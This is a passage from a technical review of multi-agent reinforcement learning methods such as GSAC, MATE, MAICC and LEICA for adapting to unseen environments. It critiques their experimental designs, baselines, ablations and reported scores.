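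The choice of label could greatly affect throughput. Suppose a multi-task policy has learned the best behaviour for each source in the two-user channel. Given the label for 0.8, it plays "one sends" in the target and delivers 0.65 packets per slot, the best achievable. Given the label for 0.2, it plays "both send" and delivers 0.455. Given the label for 0.5, it could do either, because the two behaviours perform equally well in training.

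The steady improvement of SAC-MTL is also hard to reconcile with its description. A policy with fixed weights and a fixed label should have the same expected return in every episode. Rising returns suggest that it kept training in the target environment or changed its label, and either would make it a different kind of baseline from the one described.

GSAC may face a version of the same problem. In the target, the agents use its policy but not its critic, and the description of the experiment doesn't explain how the policy uses the estimated factor p. If the policy takes p as a number in a formula, it can interpolate between what it learned at 0.5 and at 0.8. If the policy is a table, as the critic is, it has no entry for an estimate such as 0.64, and the agents have to round to one of the source values. GSAC would then be a multi-task policy with a label chosen from data, and its lead over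 SAC-MTL would show only that choosing the label this way works better than using whatever label SAC-MTL received.

### Whether the 20 recorded runs count

Liang and colleagues don't say whether the plots include GSAC's 20 recorded runs in the target or start after them.

If the 20 recorded episodes come before the comparison begins, GSAC starts with experience in the target that the other methods lack. Counting those episodes would move its curve 20 episodes to the right, so it would act on its finished estimate in only ten of the first 30 episodes. Its return in the other 20 would depend on the policy used to record them, and might be poor if the users were acting at random.

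The recordings may add little burden in practice. Users could make them while following the trained policy with a default value of p, then switch to a rough estimate after a run or two. An experiment that plotted return against all target data, including the recordings, would show whether the burden is small, and GSAC might still perform better.

Thirty episodes are also very little training for methods that have to change their weights. Each episode allows one policy update, with a step size of 0.01, and the published algorithm resets the critic to zero before every episode. Each user has two on-off queue entries and up to five actions, which gives up to 20 combinations, so the critic's table for a neighbourhood of five users has up to 20⁵ (3.2 million) entries. An episode of ten slots visits at most ten of them. Few are visited twice, so most of the values the critic records are a tenth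 of the immediate reward. Qu and colleagues also reset the critic, but suggest carrying it over between episodes as an improvement.

If the experiments followed the published algorithm, SAC-FT was probably still close to its compromise policy after 30 episodes, and SAC-LFS close to its untrained one. The early ranking would then mainly reflect these starting points. Comparing starting points is fair when target data are scarce, but it shows little about how fast fine-tuning works.

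### Inputs that are there to be removed

GSAC's pruning drops two of the four entries in each wireless user's state, the channel reading and the grid position. In the original benchmark by Qu and colleagues, the state contains only the queue, so the pruning recovers the original state.

Liang and colleagues use the extra entries to show that pruning helps, since they expect smaller tables to allow faster learning without much loss of accuracy. This is a legitimate aim because real systems record many irrelevant readings, but it makes the adaptation results harder to interpret. If the comparison methods received all four entries, as the contrast with "truncation-only" methods suggests, then GSAC had two advantages, a cleaner input and an estimate of p.

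Of the two irrelevant entries, the channel reading probably does more harm than the user's position. A user's position never changes, and each user has its own policy and critic, so position is a constant input to them and shouldn't slow learning. Even if the channel reading takes only two values, including it multiplies the number of possible states for a neighbourhood of five users by 32, and a method that keeps it must learn separately what to do in each state.

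An additional run of GSAC without pruning would have separated the two advantages. Liang and colleagues define this version and prove their convergence and adaptation results for it first, but they report no experiment with it. Removing the extra entries from the competing methods' inputs would also have separated the advantages.

### How much the arrival rate matters at 0.65

Even a perfect estimate of p is useful only if it changes what the users should do. In the two-user channel, it makes no difference at the main target, because "one sends" is the best policy there and also has the highest average return over the source rates. SAC-FT could therefore have learned that policy before any fine-tuning, and GSAC could not improve on it.

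The wireless benchmark is more complicated, but GSAC's policies take the neighbours' states as inputs, which further reduces the value of knowing p. A user can see whether its neighbours have packets waiting. In the two-user channel, this would make p useless, because the best rule at every arrival rate would be for user 1 to send whenever it has a packet and user 2 to send whenever user 1 has none. On the grid, p still helps a user guess what is happening two links away, which it cannot see, and how likely a new packet is in the next slot.

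There may also be enough access points to avoid collisions entirely. If every corner has one, including those on the outer edge, the 25 users have 36 access points. Each user could always send to the top-left corner of its own cell, and no two would collide. If all the access points were equally reliable, no policy could do better at any p. If only the inner corners have access points, the 25 users share 16, and collisions are harder to avoid.

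When access points differ in reliability, the best choice depends on p again, though mostly at low values. Suppose two users can both reach access point A, which works 90% of the time, and access point B, which works 30% of the time. They cannot see each other's queues, and packets last one slot. Using one access point each delivers 1.2p packets per slot. If both use A, they deliver 1.8p(1 − p), which is better only when p is below one third. This threshold never rises above 0.5, however unreliable B is, so the users should use one access point each at rates of both 0.65 and 0.8.

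Two-slot deadlines could create some dependence on p that these simplified cases miss. Still, the cases suggest that a policy trained at 0.8 may already have learned most of what it needs at 0.65, much as Smirnov and colleagues' windy grid left little for an agent to infer. Liang and colleagues do not report a direct check, which would be to run the trained GSAC policy in the target environment with a wrong value of p, such as 0.2. If its return hardly fell, its lead over the other methods would have to come from something other than the estimate.

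### The traffic test

Each agent in the traffic simulation controls a stretch of road, or link. Its state is the number of vehicles waiting to make each possible turn, and its action switches the signal for each turn on or off. When a signal is on, a random number of waiting vehicles move to the next link, where they split in random proportions among the queues for each turn. The reward is minus the number of vehicles waiting. Each run lasts 50 steps, and the agents again record 20 runs per domain.

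The source domains have low, medium and high flow, and the target has an intermediate level. Liang and colleagues give no numbers for these levels, so it isn't clear how the target differs from the medium source. If the two are close, the test nearly repeats a training condition.

The "flow" that changes is the number of vehicles a green signal can release. Qu and colleagues adapted their simplified model from earlier work on signal control, and the published equation has no term for vehicles entering from outside the network. A higher flow therefore means that queues can empty faster, not that more cars arrive, as they would at rush hour.

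Traffic flow is harder to estimate than a packet rate. If a signal could release five vehicles but only three are waiting, the record shows three leaving, and a red signal gives no information about flow. Medium and high flow can therefore look identical when queues are short, and how much the agents learn depends on how they set the signals while recording. A successful estimate in the traffic test would be better evidence for the method than one in the wireless test, but no estimation errors are reported for either.

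Liang and colleagues report that GSAC adapted faster than SAC-LFS on grids of 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 intersections, with shorter queues and more stable behaviour. They give the size of each network as its number of intersections (9, 16 or 25), but the agents in their model are road links. A 3×3 grid of two-way streets has 24 links between its intersections, so the number of agents is uncertain.

Beating a policy that starts from scratch shows that training in related domains helps, but not that estimating the flow does, because SAC-FT might have done just as well without an estimate. The paper also mentions the max-pressure controller, an established way of setting traffic signals, but doesn't test it.

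The traffic test may be less extensive because it was added during review. Liang and colleagues thank their reviewers for suggesting two more comparison methods and another benchmark. A set of their slides covers only the wireless network and compares GSAC only with learning from scratch, so the additions were probably SAC-MTL, SAC-FT and the traffic test.

### What the authors leave for later

Liang and colleagues say their main limitation is that both benchmarks are fully observed and tabular, meaning that the states and actions are few enough to list. They plan to replace the tables with learned functions that can handle continuous states, test larger and more varied networks, and allow for partial observation. Partial observation would change the estimation problem most, because a user that could not observe every arrival could no longer find p by counting.

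Fine-tuning after the estimate is another open possibility. Huang and colleagues listed it as future work for AdaRL, along with data from outside the training distribution. The wireless test includes fine-tuning only as a competing method. A team could instead start from GSAC's policy and estimate, then update the weights as more target data came in, which would give it a way to recover if either was wrong.

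## Experiments in which the team infers the new environment from its own history

GSAC uses an explicit model in which one factor, such as the packet rate, distinguishes the domains. Designers often can't write down such a model, and may not know what has changed. A context encoder, which doesn't need one, is a network that turns an agent's recent history into a short vector, called an embedding, which the policy receives as an extra input. For the two users on the channel, the vector would probably come to track the share of recent slots with an arrival, even though nobody had specified that arrivals matter.

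### MATE: an embedding followed by long fine-tuning

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to teams with a method called MATE. At each step, a recurrent encoder takes in the latest observation, action and reward, and updates a mean and a variance for the embedding z. A decoder receives a sample of z together with the current observation and action, and has to predict what happens next. Training lowers the loss

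‖ô − o′‖² + ‖r̂ − r‖² + β · KL

where ô and r̂ are the predictions of the next observation o′ and the reward r. KL measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the weight of that term. The decoder can predict well in several tasks only if z contains information about the current one, so the encoder learns to tell tasks apart without labels. It starts afresh in every episode.

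MATE has three variants. In independent MATE, each agent has its own encoder and uses only its own history. Centralised MATE uses a single encoder for all the agents' histories, so the agents must keep communicating after deployment. Mixed MATE keeps the separate encoders, but during training the decoder receives a weighted mixture of their embeddings, and the weights depend on all the agents' observations. In one warehouse run, the weight shifted to the first agent when it reached the shelves, which its teammate had not yet seen.

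After training in the source tasks, Schäfer and colleagues froze the encoders and kept training the policies and critics in the target task for 5 to 50 million steps. Given the episode lengths, that is at least 50,000 episodes per target and in some cases 400,000 or more. In the box-pushing tests, training lasted four times as long in the target as in the source. MATE's scores therefore show whether an embedding helps fine-tuning, but do not measure adaptation from a few episodes.

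The table gives selected final returns. Each is an interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the results) over five seeds.

| Target task | From scratch | Fine-tuned, no embedding | Independent MATE | Centralised MATE | Mixed MATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, 12×12 grid | 0.69 | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 2.32 |
| Box pushing, 20×20 grid | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Larger warehouse, two agents | 0.02 | 8.54 | 5.97 | 10.90 | 7.96 |
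| Corridor warehouse, four agents | 50.13 | 42.75 | 43.12 | 45.53 | 43.96 |
| Warehouse with shelves on one side, after training with both | 12.39 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.08 | 0.02 |

Embeddings helped most in box pushing, where the box moves only if both agents push. Mixed MATE beat fine-tuning without an embedding in 13 of the 18 target tasks, but in seven of those 13 the gap was smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. Training from scratch beat mixed MATE in seven of the 18. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that in the corridor warehouses the pretrained policies explored less than policies trained from scratch, which an embedding does not correct.

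Recognising a task did not always raise the return. Centralised MATE was trained in warehouses with shelves on one side, and its embeddings for an unfamiliar layout with shelves on both sides formed a clearly separate cluster. But its final return in that transfer was 3.45, compared with 7.06 for fine-tuning without an embedding, though both results varied widely between seeds.

The policies without an embedding were also recurrent, so they could have learned to recognise tasks on their own. In some benchmarks, doing so may help little. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) argues that many cooperative tasks do not require reasoning from history, which is considered essential in the theory. In the foraging tasks, where agents gather food on a grid, most returns hardly changed between the start and the end of fine-tuning.

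### MAICC: retrieving earlier runs instead of changing weights

A second line of work adapts policies without fine-tuning. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced a way to train a transformer on the complete learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The histories run from early failures to later successes, so a model that imitates them also imitates the improvement. It can then get better at a new task from one episode to the next without changing its weights.

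*Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, by Jiang, Lin and colleagues, extends this to teams with a method called MAICC. The method first trains a centralised embedding model on recorded runs from many training tasks. The model receives every agent's observations and actions, and learns to predict each agent's action, each agent's next observation and the team's reward. It predicts the reward as a sum with one term per agent, and each term estimates how much that agent contributed.

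No agent has all this information after deployment, so Jiang and colleagues train a decentralised embedding model. It takes as input one agent's observations and actions, the team's reward, and signals that mark the end of the episode and the completion of the task. It is trained to match the embedding that the centralised model produced for the same moment.

To choose an action, an agent embeds its run so far and searches a memory for the most similar runs, retrieving three in the foraging tests and two in the combat tests. A second transformer receives the retrieved runs followed by the current one, and outputs the action.

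The memory mixes recordings from the training tasks with the runs made so far in the target. In episode t of T, the share from the training tasks is

β = exp(−λt/T)

with λ set so that β falls to 1% by the last episode. It is 32% a quarter of the way through and 10% at the halfway point. At first the team has almost no experience of the target and has to borrow from other tasks. Later it relies on its own runs.

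In the target, the search also favours successful runs. Each stored run gets the score

similarity + αR + (1 − α)Rᵢ

where R is the team's return in that run and Rᵢ is the estimate of agent i's own contribution, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The experiments used α = 0.8. The last term deals with credit assignment, the problem of working out who earned a shared reward. Without it, an agent that did nothing useful while its teammates succeeded would retrieve that run as a good example to follow.

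### MAICC's scores and ablations

Jiang and colleagues used two sizes of a foraging grid and four sets of battles from the video game StarCraft II. The teams had 200 episodes in each foraging task and 100 in each battle task. The reported scores are averages over 50 test runs, with five trained models each tested on ten tasks.

In the larger foraging test, three agents start from fixed positions on a 9×9 grid, see only the adjacent cells and have 20 steps to find one item of food and pick it up together. The food stays in the same place across episodes. The team gets 0.33 when each agent first reaches the food and 1 for picking it up, so the maximum is 1.99. MAICC scored 1.71 in the last episode, so its retained performance is at least 86%. In the most varied set of battles, it scored 14.51 out of the 20 given for a complete victory.

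Jiang and colleagues compared MAICC with two in-context methods designed for single agents (AT and RADT), two multi-agent methods that do not learn during the test (MADT and HiSSD), and a version of MAICC without the centralised model. MAICC did best in all six settings. They report that in the more complex battles it was the only method that clearly improved over the episodes, and that the single-agent methods did about as well there as the ones that cannot adapt. They plot the other methods' returns but do not tabulate them. None of these methods fine-tunes its weights in the target environment, so the comparison doesn't show how well fine-tuning on the same 200 episodes would have worked.

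The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, come with figures. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of MAICC | Foraging, 9×9 grid | Most varied battles |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.71 ± 0.08 | 14.51 ± 0.46 |
| Memory holds only runs from the target | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 12.16 ± 0.72 |
| Memory holds only runs from training tasks | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 11.17 ± 0.64 |
| Ranking ignores individual contributions | 1.64 ± 0.08 | 13.61 ± 0.40 |
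| As above, and embeddings trained without reward prediction | 1.60 ± 0.12 | 12.32 ± 0.48 |

Combining earlier runs with runs from the target in memory matters most. With either source alone, the foraging team averages less than the 0.99 it would earn just by bringing all three agents to the food. The 200 target runs are therefore far from enough on their own, and much of the apparent fast learning depends on a good library of earlier runs. The evidence for credit assignment is weaker, since its effect in foraging is within the margin of error and the two intervals in the battles are barely separate.

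MAICC's memory schedule depends on T, the planned number of test episodes, so its return after 20 episodes on these curves can't be treated as the result of a 20-episode budget. After 20 of 200 episodes, 63% of the memory still comes from the training tasks, whereas with T = 20 the share would be down to 1%. Measuring performance on a small budget requires a separate test for each T.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the total return lost over the T episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is H^(3/2) · ω · √(AT), for episodes of H steps, ω possible observations and A actions. With rewards of at most 1 per step, no team can lose more than HT. For the larger foraging test (H = 20, A = 6, T = 200), the bound is below that limit only if ω is 1, meaning an agent always sees the same thing. In the proof, the training tasks' share of the memory, averaged over the whole test,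 shrinks as T grows. In the experiments this share stays at about a fifth, so the √T rate does not apply to them.

### When teammates infer different environments

The members of a team may each have a reasonable idea of their environment and still act on conflicting plans. A single agent doesn't have this problem, even when its idea of the environment is wrong, because it acts on only one plan.

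Suppose that on the two-user channel, with p = 0.8, one user's transmissions now get through only half the time, and the users have to work out whose link is weak. The team delivers 0.80 packets per slot if only the user with the good link sends, and 0.40 if only the other user sends. If each user believes its own link is the good one, both send and the team delivers 0.24. If each believes the other's link is the good one, neither sends and the team delivers nothing.

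If each user identifies the good link correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other, they deliver about 0.67 packets per slot on average. If they acted on a single shared guess that was also right 90% of the time, they would deliver 0.76. About two thirds of the loss from imperfect inference therefore comes from disagreement, which the users could avoid without becoming more accurate.

Agents can agree on a plan that is a poor one. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) describes two agents looking for fires. Each has checked its own cell, found it empty and not told the other. Each is therefore most uncertain about the other's cell, so both choose the same joint plan, which is to swap places. Had they pooled their observations, both would have gone to a third cell that neither had checked.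 Shimron and Indelman call agreement on a joint plan action consistency, and reserve optimal action consistency for cases where all agents choose the plan that is best given the pooled observations. In their method, an agent considers what its teammate might have observed and calculates how likely each joint plan is to be the best one given everything the team has seen. If one plan is likely enough, the agent acts on it, and otherwise it triggers communication. The method requires a known model of the environment, which a team in an unfamiliar environment may lack.

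A simpler remedy is to keep the agents' beliefs identical. *Cost of Structural Learning Under Censored Feedback* (2026) gives every agent the same deterministic planner, so agents with identical beliefs produce identical joint plans and communicate only to keep those beliefs identical. They agree in advance on how to merge beliefs and when to synchronise. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), swapping best guesses alone would not be enough, because agents can reconcile persistently different beliefs only if the exchange itself is common knowledge. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly that centralised training leaves a team with no way to realign once conditions change, and calls for occasional coordination during execution.

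MATE and MAICC deal with the problem mainly in training. Centralised MATE gives all agents the same embedding. In the larger two-agent warehouse it scored 10.90, against 5.97 for independent MATE, but the shared embedding also contains more information, so the gap reflects that extra information as well as the agreement between agents. In mixed MATE, the weights depend on all agents' observations and are not available after deployment, so each agent still acts on its own embedding.

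MAICC trains each agent's embedding to resemble the one that the whole team's data would produce. This helps only to the extent that an agent's own history contains clues to what its teammates have seen. In the foraging test, the other agents can infer from a team reward of 0.33 at step 6 that someone has reached the food in six moves, but not who or in which direction. The version without the centralised model scored lower, but it also lost the split of the reward into individual contributions, so its score does not isolate the effect on agreement between teammates. Counting how often teammates retrieve runs from the same training task would measure agreement more directly.

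In *DeReCo*, Shibata, Sota and colleagues (2026) gave two robots the task of lifting an object together without knowing its mass, friction or shape. They first trained the policies with these properties as inputs, then trained a recurrent encoder to reproduce the resulting representation from one robot's observations. Finally, they retrained the policies to work with the encoder. Each robot therefore estimates a representation of the same object from its own observations.

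On six unfamiliar shapes in simulation, robots trained with DeReCo succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 68% for the best baseline. Baselines that learned the recurrent encoder and the coordination at the same time succeeded in 36% and 40%. DeReCo trained for 50,000 steps in each of its two phases, while the baselines trained for 50,000 in total, which may explain part of its lead. With real robots, DeReCo succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the method it was compared with succeeded in none.

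The same experiment shows how much a meaningless label can hurt performance, which was the worry about SAC-MTL in the wireless test. One policy received the true mass and friction plus a one-hot label for the object's shape, and it succeeded in 91% of trials on the training objects. New shapes had no label, so Shibata and colleagues supplied a random one, and success fell to 45%.

### What changed in the unseen tasks

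"Unseen task" covers several kinds of change. *cMALC-D* (2025) uses a definition for teams in which a context alters only how the state changes in response to actions, while the rewards stay fixed. Few of the tests make only this kind of change, as a new packet rate would.

| Test | What differs in the target | Data from the target | Weights updated there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAC, wireless | Packet rate | 20 episodes | No |
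| MATE | Layout, grid size, food levels or penalties | At least 50,000 episodes | Yes |
| MAICC, foraging | Position of the food | 200 episodes | No |
| MAICC, battles | Number and types of units, sometimes starting positions | 100 episodes | No |
| DeReCo | Shape of the object | Current episode only | No |

In MAICC's foraging test, only the goal's location changes, and the agents move as before. New unit types change the dynamics of a battle, but the team size changes too: the three single-race sets had 5, 7 or 10 allied units in training and 3 to 12 in testing. Some of MATE's targets change only a penalty. In its navigation test, the collision penalty rose from 1 to 5 or 50, and the policies stayed almost the same throughout fine-tuning. DeReCo varies physical parameters, but it draws mass and friction from the same ranges in training and testing, so the new element is the shape.

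*Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025) tests a clearer parameter shift, in which four-legged robots tow a load without being given its weight. Two robots led and two followed at first. When the experimenters added weight, three led and one followed. This regrouping shows that the policies respond to the weight, but it doesn't show how close the new formation is to the best one.

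### Return against the number of target episodes

In their cooking benchmark, Jing and colleagues trained in-context methods on about 150 million recorded steps with 80 partners produced by reinforcement learning, then tested them with hand-written partners. Return stayed flat over the 100 test episodes. With new partners in familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged a return of 8.1 and a related method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, averaged 7.4, the same as an agent acting at random. When the kitchens were new too, the two methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, against 8.0 for random actions.

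Some of this flatness may come from the benchmark. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable partners earned between 35 and 40 with every agent, including the random one. The two least capable kinds of partner rarely earned anything with any agent. Training an agent directly with each test partner would show how much an agent could gain by working out how that partner behaves.

In one kitchen, however, the agents almost certainly failed to adapt. Algorithm Distillation averaged −7.9 there and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9, while the random agent scored 0. The game deducts points for wrong deliveries, so an agent that responded to its own losses could have reduced them by no longer delivering. Neither lengthening the models' input history from 250 to 2,000 steps (20 episodes) nor adding the partner's actions to it consistently improved the results.

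Single-agent results are more encouraging when the shift is in the dynamics. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a model that predicts the next state, with its weights frozen and the same questions used at every amount of context. On unseen combinations of familiar mechanisms, accuracy rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with the most, although predicting well is easier than acting well. Under an unfamiliar rule that made a gate block sideways movement, context improved accuracy overall but reduced it for the moves that the gate should have stopped.

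## Tests on held-out conditions without adaptation data

An adaptation curve starts at the return a team gets before it has any data from the target environment. Many studies measure only this starting point, across a range of targets. The experimenters divide the possible conditions into a seen set, used in training, and an unseen set, used for zero-shot tests, and report the average return on each.

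This kind of test shows how well a team performs when it has no time to collect data. Its results also depend less on the choice of a single target than a curve measured only at p = 0.65. The seen score helps separate teams that never learned the task from teams that learned it but can't transfer. But the test does not measure how quickly a team would recover with data, which could differ greatly between two teams with the same unseen score.

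Results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of simulated battles, show why the split became necessary. Ellis, Cook and colleagues note in *SMACv2* that algorithms had reached near-perfect scores on it. Their harder version generates new scenarios for testing. Kim and colleagues kept the battles the same but changed how the enemy fights. Teams that won almost every battle against the standard scripted enemy did badly against other scripts.

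### The 189 battle conditions

The enemy script has five settings: whether the enemies shoot, which unit they attack, whether they persist, how they move and which unit they target. An enemy that shoots has 54 possible combinations of the other settings. One that doesn't shoot has nine, because two of the settings no longer apply. That makes 63 strategies, and three starting distances bring the total to 189 conditions.

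Kim and colleagues trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 of these conditions and tested them on 3, 5 or 10 others. They used five battles, ranging from 5 marines against 6 to 10 marines against 11, with eight seeds each and 10 million training steps per run.

Every individual setting in the test sets also appears in training, so only the combinations are new. Seven of the ten held-out conditions in the large set differ from some training condition in just one setting, as do two of the three in the small set. In the medium set, all five differ from every training condition in at least two settings. The small set does not vary the starting distance.

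### How LEICA works

LEICA, the method Kim and colleagues propose, starts by splitting the state into two parts. The first part, which includes the allies' positions and the enemies' health, responds directly to the team's actions within a step. The second part, which includes the enemies' positions and the allies' health, depends mainly on what the enemy does. The team can still affect the second part with a delay, for example when an ally moves and an enemy follows it a step later.

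LEICA can find this split automatically. It trains a model to predict the next state, varies one agent's action at a time, and checks which parts of the prediction change. The split stays fixed after the first tenth of training. A second version uses a split made by hand.

Each agent also has a context encoder. Using its output, one model predicts the directly responsive part of the state and another predicts the enemy's response. LEICA then asks how much a small change in each directly responsive variable would alter the predicted response, and how much it would alter the critic's estimate of the team's future reward. A mixture of the two scores gives variable j its weight wⱼ. The agent's bonus is

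Σⱼ wⱼ ( |ŝⱼ(a) − sⱼ| − average of |ŝⱼ(a′) − sⱼ| )

where sⱼ is the variable's current value and ŝⱼ(a) is its predicted next value after action a. The average covers the actions a′ that the agent's own policy might have chosen. Suppose an ally's position has a weight of 0.2, the chosen move shifts it by 1 unit, and the policy's average action would shift it by 0.4. The bonus is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. LEICA multiplies this by 0.03 and adds it to the team's reward.

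The bonus depends on the size of a change but not its direction, so an ally still has to learn from the ordinary reward whether to draw the enemies in or stay away from them.

The influence score gives the method its name (Learning Exogenous Influence for Coordination and Adaptation), but it matters mainly early in training because its share of the mixture falls exponentially. In the automatic version, which gives no bonus until the split is fixed, the share has dropped to 37% when the bonus starts. By halfway through training, it is below 1%, and the weights depend almost entirely on the critic.

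### Win rates on seen and unseen conditions

LEICA builds on MAPPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm whose critic receives the full state during training. QMIX and SHAQ instead learn values for the agents' actions. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Method | Small, seen / unseen | Medium, seen / unseen | Large, seen / unseen | Overall, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 / 66.5 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 53.5 / 17.2 | 61.0 / 34.5 |
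| MAPPO with context encoder | 83.3 / 75.2 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 53.6 / 18.2 | 64.4 / 40.1 |
| QMIX | 63.7 / 61.5 | 58.3 / 16.8 | 52.2 / 23.4 | 58.1 / 33.9 |
| SHAQ | 2.5 / 1.8 | 22.0 / 15.0 | 33.3 / 24.6 | 19.3 / 13.8 |
| LEICA, automatic split | 94.9 / 89.4 | 76.1 / 55.1 | 63.5 / 33.9 | 78.2 / 59.5 |
| LEICA, split by hand | 92.2 / 84.0 | 76.0 / 56.5 | 69.7 / 45.9 | 79.3 / 62.1 |

LEICA's lead is large, but much of it comes from playing better in general. It beats MAPPO by 25 points on unseen conditions and by 17 points on seen ones, so the gap between seen and unseen conditions shrinks only from 26.5 points to 18.7. The lead is less certain in the large set, where LEICA averages 9 points more than SHAQ on unseen conditions, with a 95% interval for the difference of −10 to 32.

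The seen and unseen conditions may not be equally hard. In the large set, five of the 30 training conditions have enemies that don't shoot, and none of the ten test conditions do. If MAPPO wins every battle against enemies that don't shoot, its win rate on the other 25 training conditions is 44.2%, and its gap falls from 36 points to 27. Six of the ten test conditions also start at the shortest distance, compared with eight of the 30 training conditions. Training another team directly on the test conditions would show how much of the remaining gap comes from unfamiliarity, but Kim and colleagues don't report doing this.

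In the table, LEICA's unseen win rate falls from 55.1% in the medium set to 33.9% in the large one. This drop may not mean that training on more conditions hurts, because the large test set contains the same five conditions as the medium one plus five more that may be harder. Comparing win rates on the shared five would settle this.

The overlap also means that the three test sets contain only 13 different conditions out of 189. The standard errors, about 3 points for the overall unseen scores, reflect variation between battles and training runs. Kim and colleagues' bootstrap confidence intervals also resample battles and runs, but not test conditions. LEICA's 59.5% is a weak estimate of how often it would win across all unseen conditions. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual scores because every method is tested on the same conditions.

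### Removing the influence reward

The ablations use the medium set and the version of LEICA with the split made by hand.

| Version | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full LEICA | 76.0 | 56.5 |
| No split of the state | 69.3 | 43.6 |
| Weights from influence only | 67.6 | 40.2 |
| Weights from the critic only | 65.7 | 37.1 |
| No influence reward, encoders kept | 59.4 | 28.1 |
| Half of the variables on the wrong side of the split | 55.6 | 22.7 |
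| MAPPO | 53.7 | 19.7 |
| Bonus not compared with the agent's average action | 29.2 | 17.0 |

With the encoders but no influence reward, the team's win rate on unseen conditions is 8 points higher than MAPPO's. Adding the reward raises it another 28 points. If the reward omits the comparison with the agent's average action, an agent earns a bonus for almost any movement, and the team does worse than MAPPO.

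Kim and colleagues also replaced some of the agents' chosen actions with random ones. With 10% of the allies' actions replaced, LEICA won 32.0% of unseen battles and MAPPO won 18.4%. At 40%, neither won any. With 10% of the enemies' actions replaced, MAPPO won 27.8% of seen battles, about half its usual rate, but at 20% it won 64.0%. Random actions should weaken the enemies, so the drop at 10% is hard to explain and is a reason for caution about the size of LEICA's lead there.

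### Why recognising the enemy helped so little

In the wireless test, the team that estimated the packet rate did best. In the battles, a context encoder added only 5.6 points to MAPPO's overall win rate on unseen conditions, and one point in the large set. Kim and colleagues conclude that the team has to recognise the current condition and also learn which of its own actions will change how the enemy responds.

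As in the tests of MATE, the policies without an encoder were already recurrent, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adding an encoder trained to make predictions, not the full benefit of recognising the enemy.

Performance on held-out conditions also depends on the kind of shift. A policy can interpolate between packet rates, but not between an enemy rule of attacking the closest unit and one of attacking the weakest. The best response to a new combination of settings may also not be a combination of the best responses to each setting. Some settings are also hard to detect. For example, if the closest unit is also the weakest, an attack on it fits both rules.

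GSAC's users also had an easier job, because they had 20 recorded runs before they acted on their estimate. In the battles, the team has to identify the enemy while fighting it, and may have lost half its units by the time it guesses correctly. Giving the encoder 20 recorded battles against each new enemy would test whether the obstacle is too little time to identify the enemy.

Recognizing an enemy immediately would not help a team that has no good response to it. The team with the context encoder lost more than a third of its battles even against enemies it had trained on, so it had much more to learn than how to tell enemies apart.

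We can't tell from this experiment how much each of these explanations contributes. Kim and colleagues don't report how accurately the encoder identifies enemies, or how well a team would do if it received the enemy's true settings as an input. They also don't test the influence reward without the encoders. Recognizing the enemy may add more than 5.6 points once a team has learned good replies.

### Altered physics in simulated robots

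Kim and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to a new packet rate. Several agents each control part of a simulated robot and have to make it move forward together. The experimenters changed the strength of its motors, its target speed, and two properties of a wind that responds to how fast it moves. The wind follows

w′ = αw + (1 − α)gv

where w is the current wind, v is the robot's forward speed, α sets how long the wind persists and g sets how strongly speed drives it. The simulator keeps w′ between −1 and 1 and adds the wind to the motor commands.

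The robots trained under four combinations of these values and were tested under three new ones. In the first new combination, all four values lie outside the training range. For example, the motor strength is 0.85, while training covered 0.90 to 1.10. The second combination has three values outside the training range, and the third has two. The test therefore requires extrapolation, which GSAC's main wireless target does not.

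LEICA earned higher returns than MAPPO in all three robot tasks, under both seen and unseen physics. This suggests that the method is useful beyond scripted enemies. But MAPPO was the only baseline, so the test doesn't show whether a context encoder alone would have been enough when only a few physical parameters shift. The test also mixes two kinds of shift, because the target speed changes the reward and not the physics. If the agents' histories contain only observations, as the description of the encoder suggests, they contain no evidence about the target speed.

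In a game of tag, Kim and colleagues used learned opponents rather than scripted ones. Switching the predators from MAPPO to LEICA raised the predators' return from 162.7 to 168.6 against the same prey. The researchers consider this preliminary evidence.

### When the team's own abilities change

In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) built a battle simulator in which experimenters can change the units, the terrain and the enemy's skill separately. Units see only what is in front of them and must face a target to hit it. The terrain includes lava that damages units, swamps that slow them and bushes that hide them.

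Lee and colleagues trained a team of agents with MAPPO, using five methods of choosing training conditions. Domain randomisation draws conditions at random, while the other four methods build a curriculum that favours conditions from which the agents seem to have the most to learn. Training used four scenarios, each with six terrain zones, and ran for 50 million steps with five seeds. For each scenario, the researchers then tested the team without further training, using four sets of allied units and three terrain layouts.

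Most methods improved substantially on new terrain, but none averaged a 50% win rate with new unit attributes. When the units changed, domain randomisation clearly beat the curricula that replay earlier training conditions, although the two did about equally well on new terrain. When Lee and colleagues varied one attribute at a time, training with varied health gave much lower win rates than training with varied speed or damage. They attribute this to health having a much wider effect on how hard a battle is, which makes it difficult for a curriculum to choose useful conditions.

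Each agent observes its own health, speed, damage and attack range, and the same information about every unit it can see. A team that could observe its new abilities directly still lost most of its battles, so these losses were not mainly due to a failure to recognize the change. This supports the view that knowing what has changed is often easier than responding to it.

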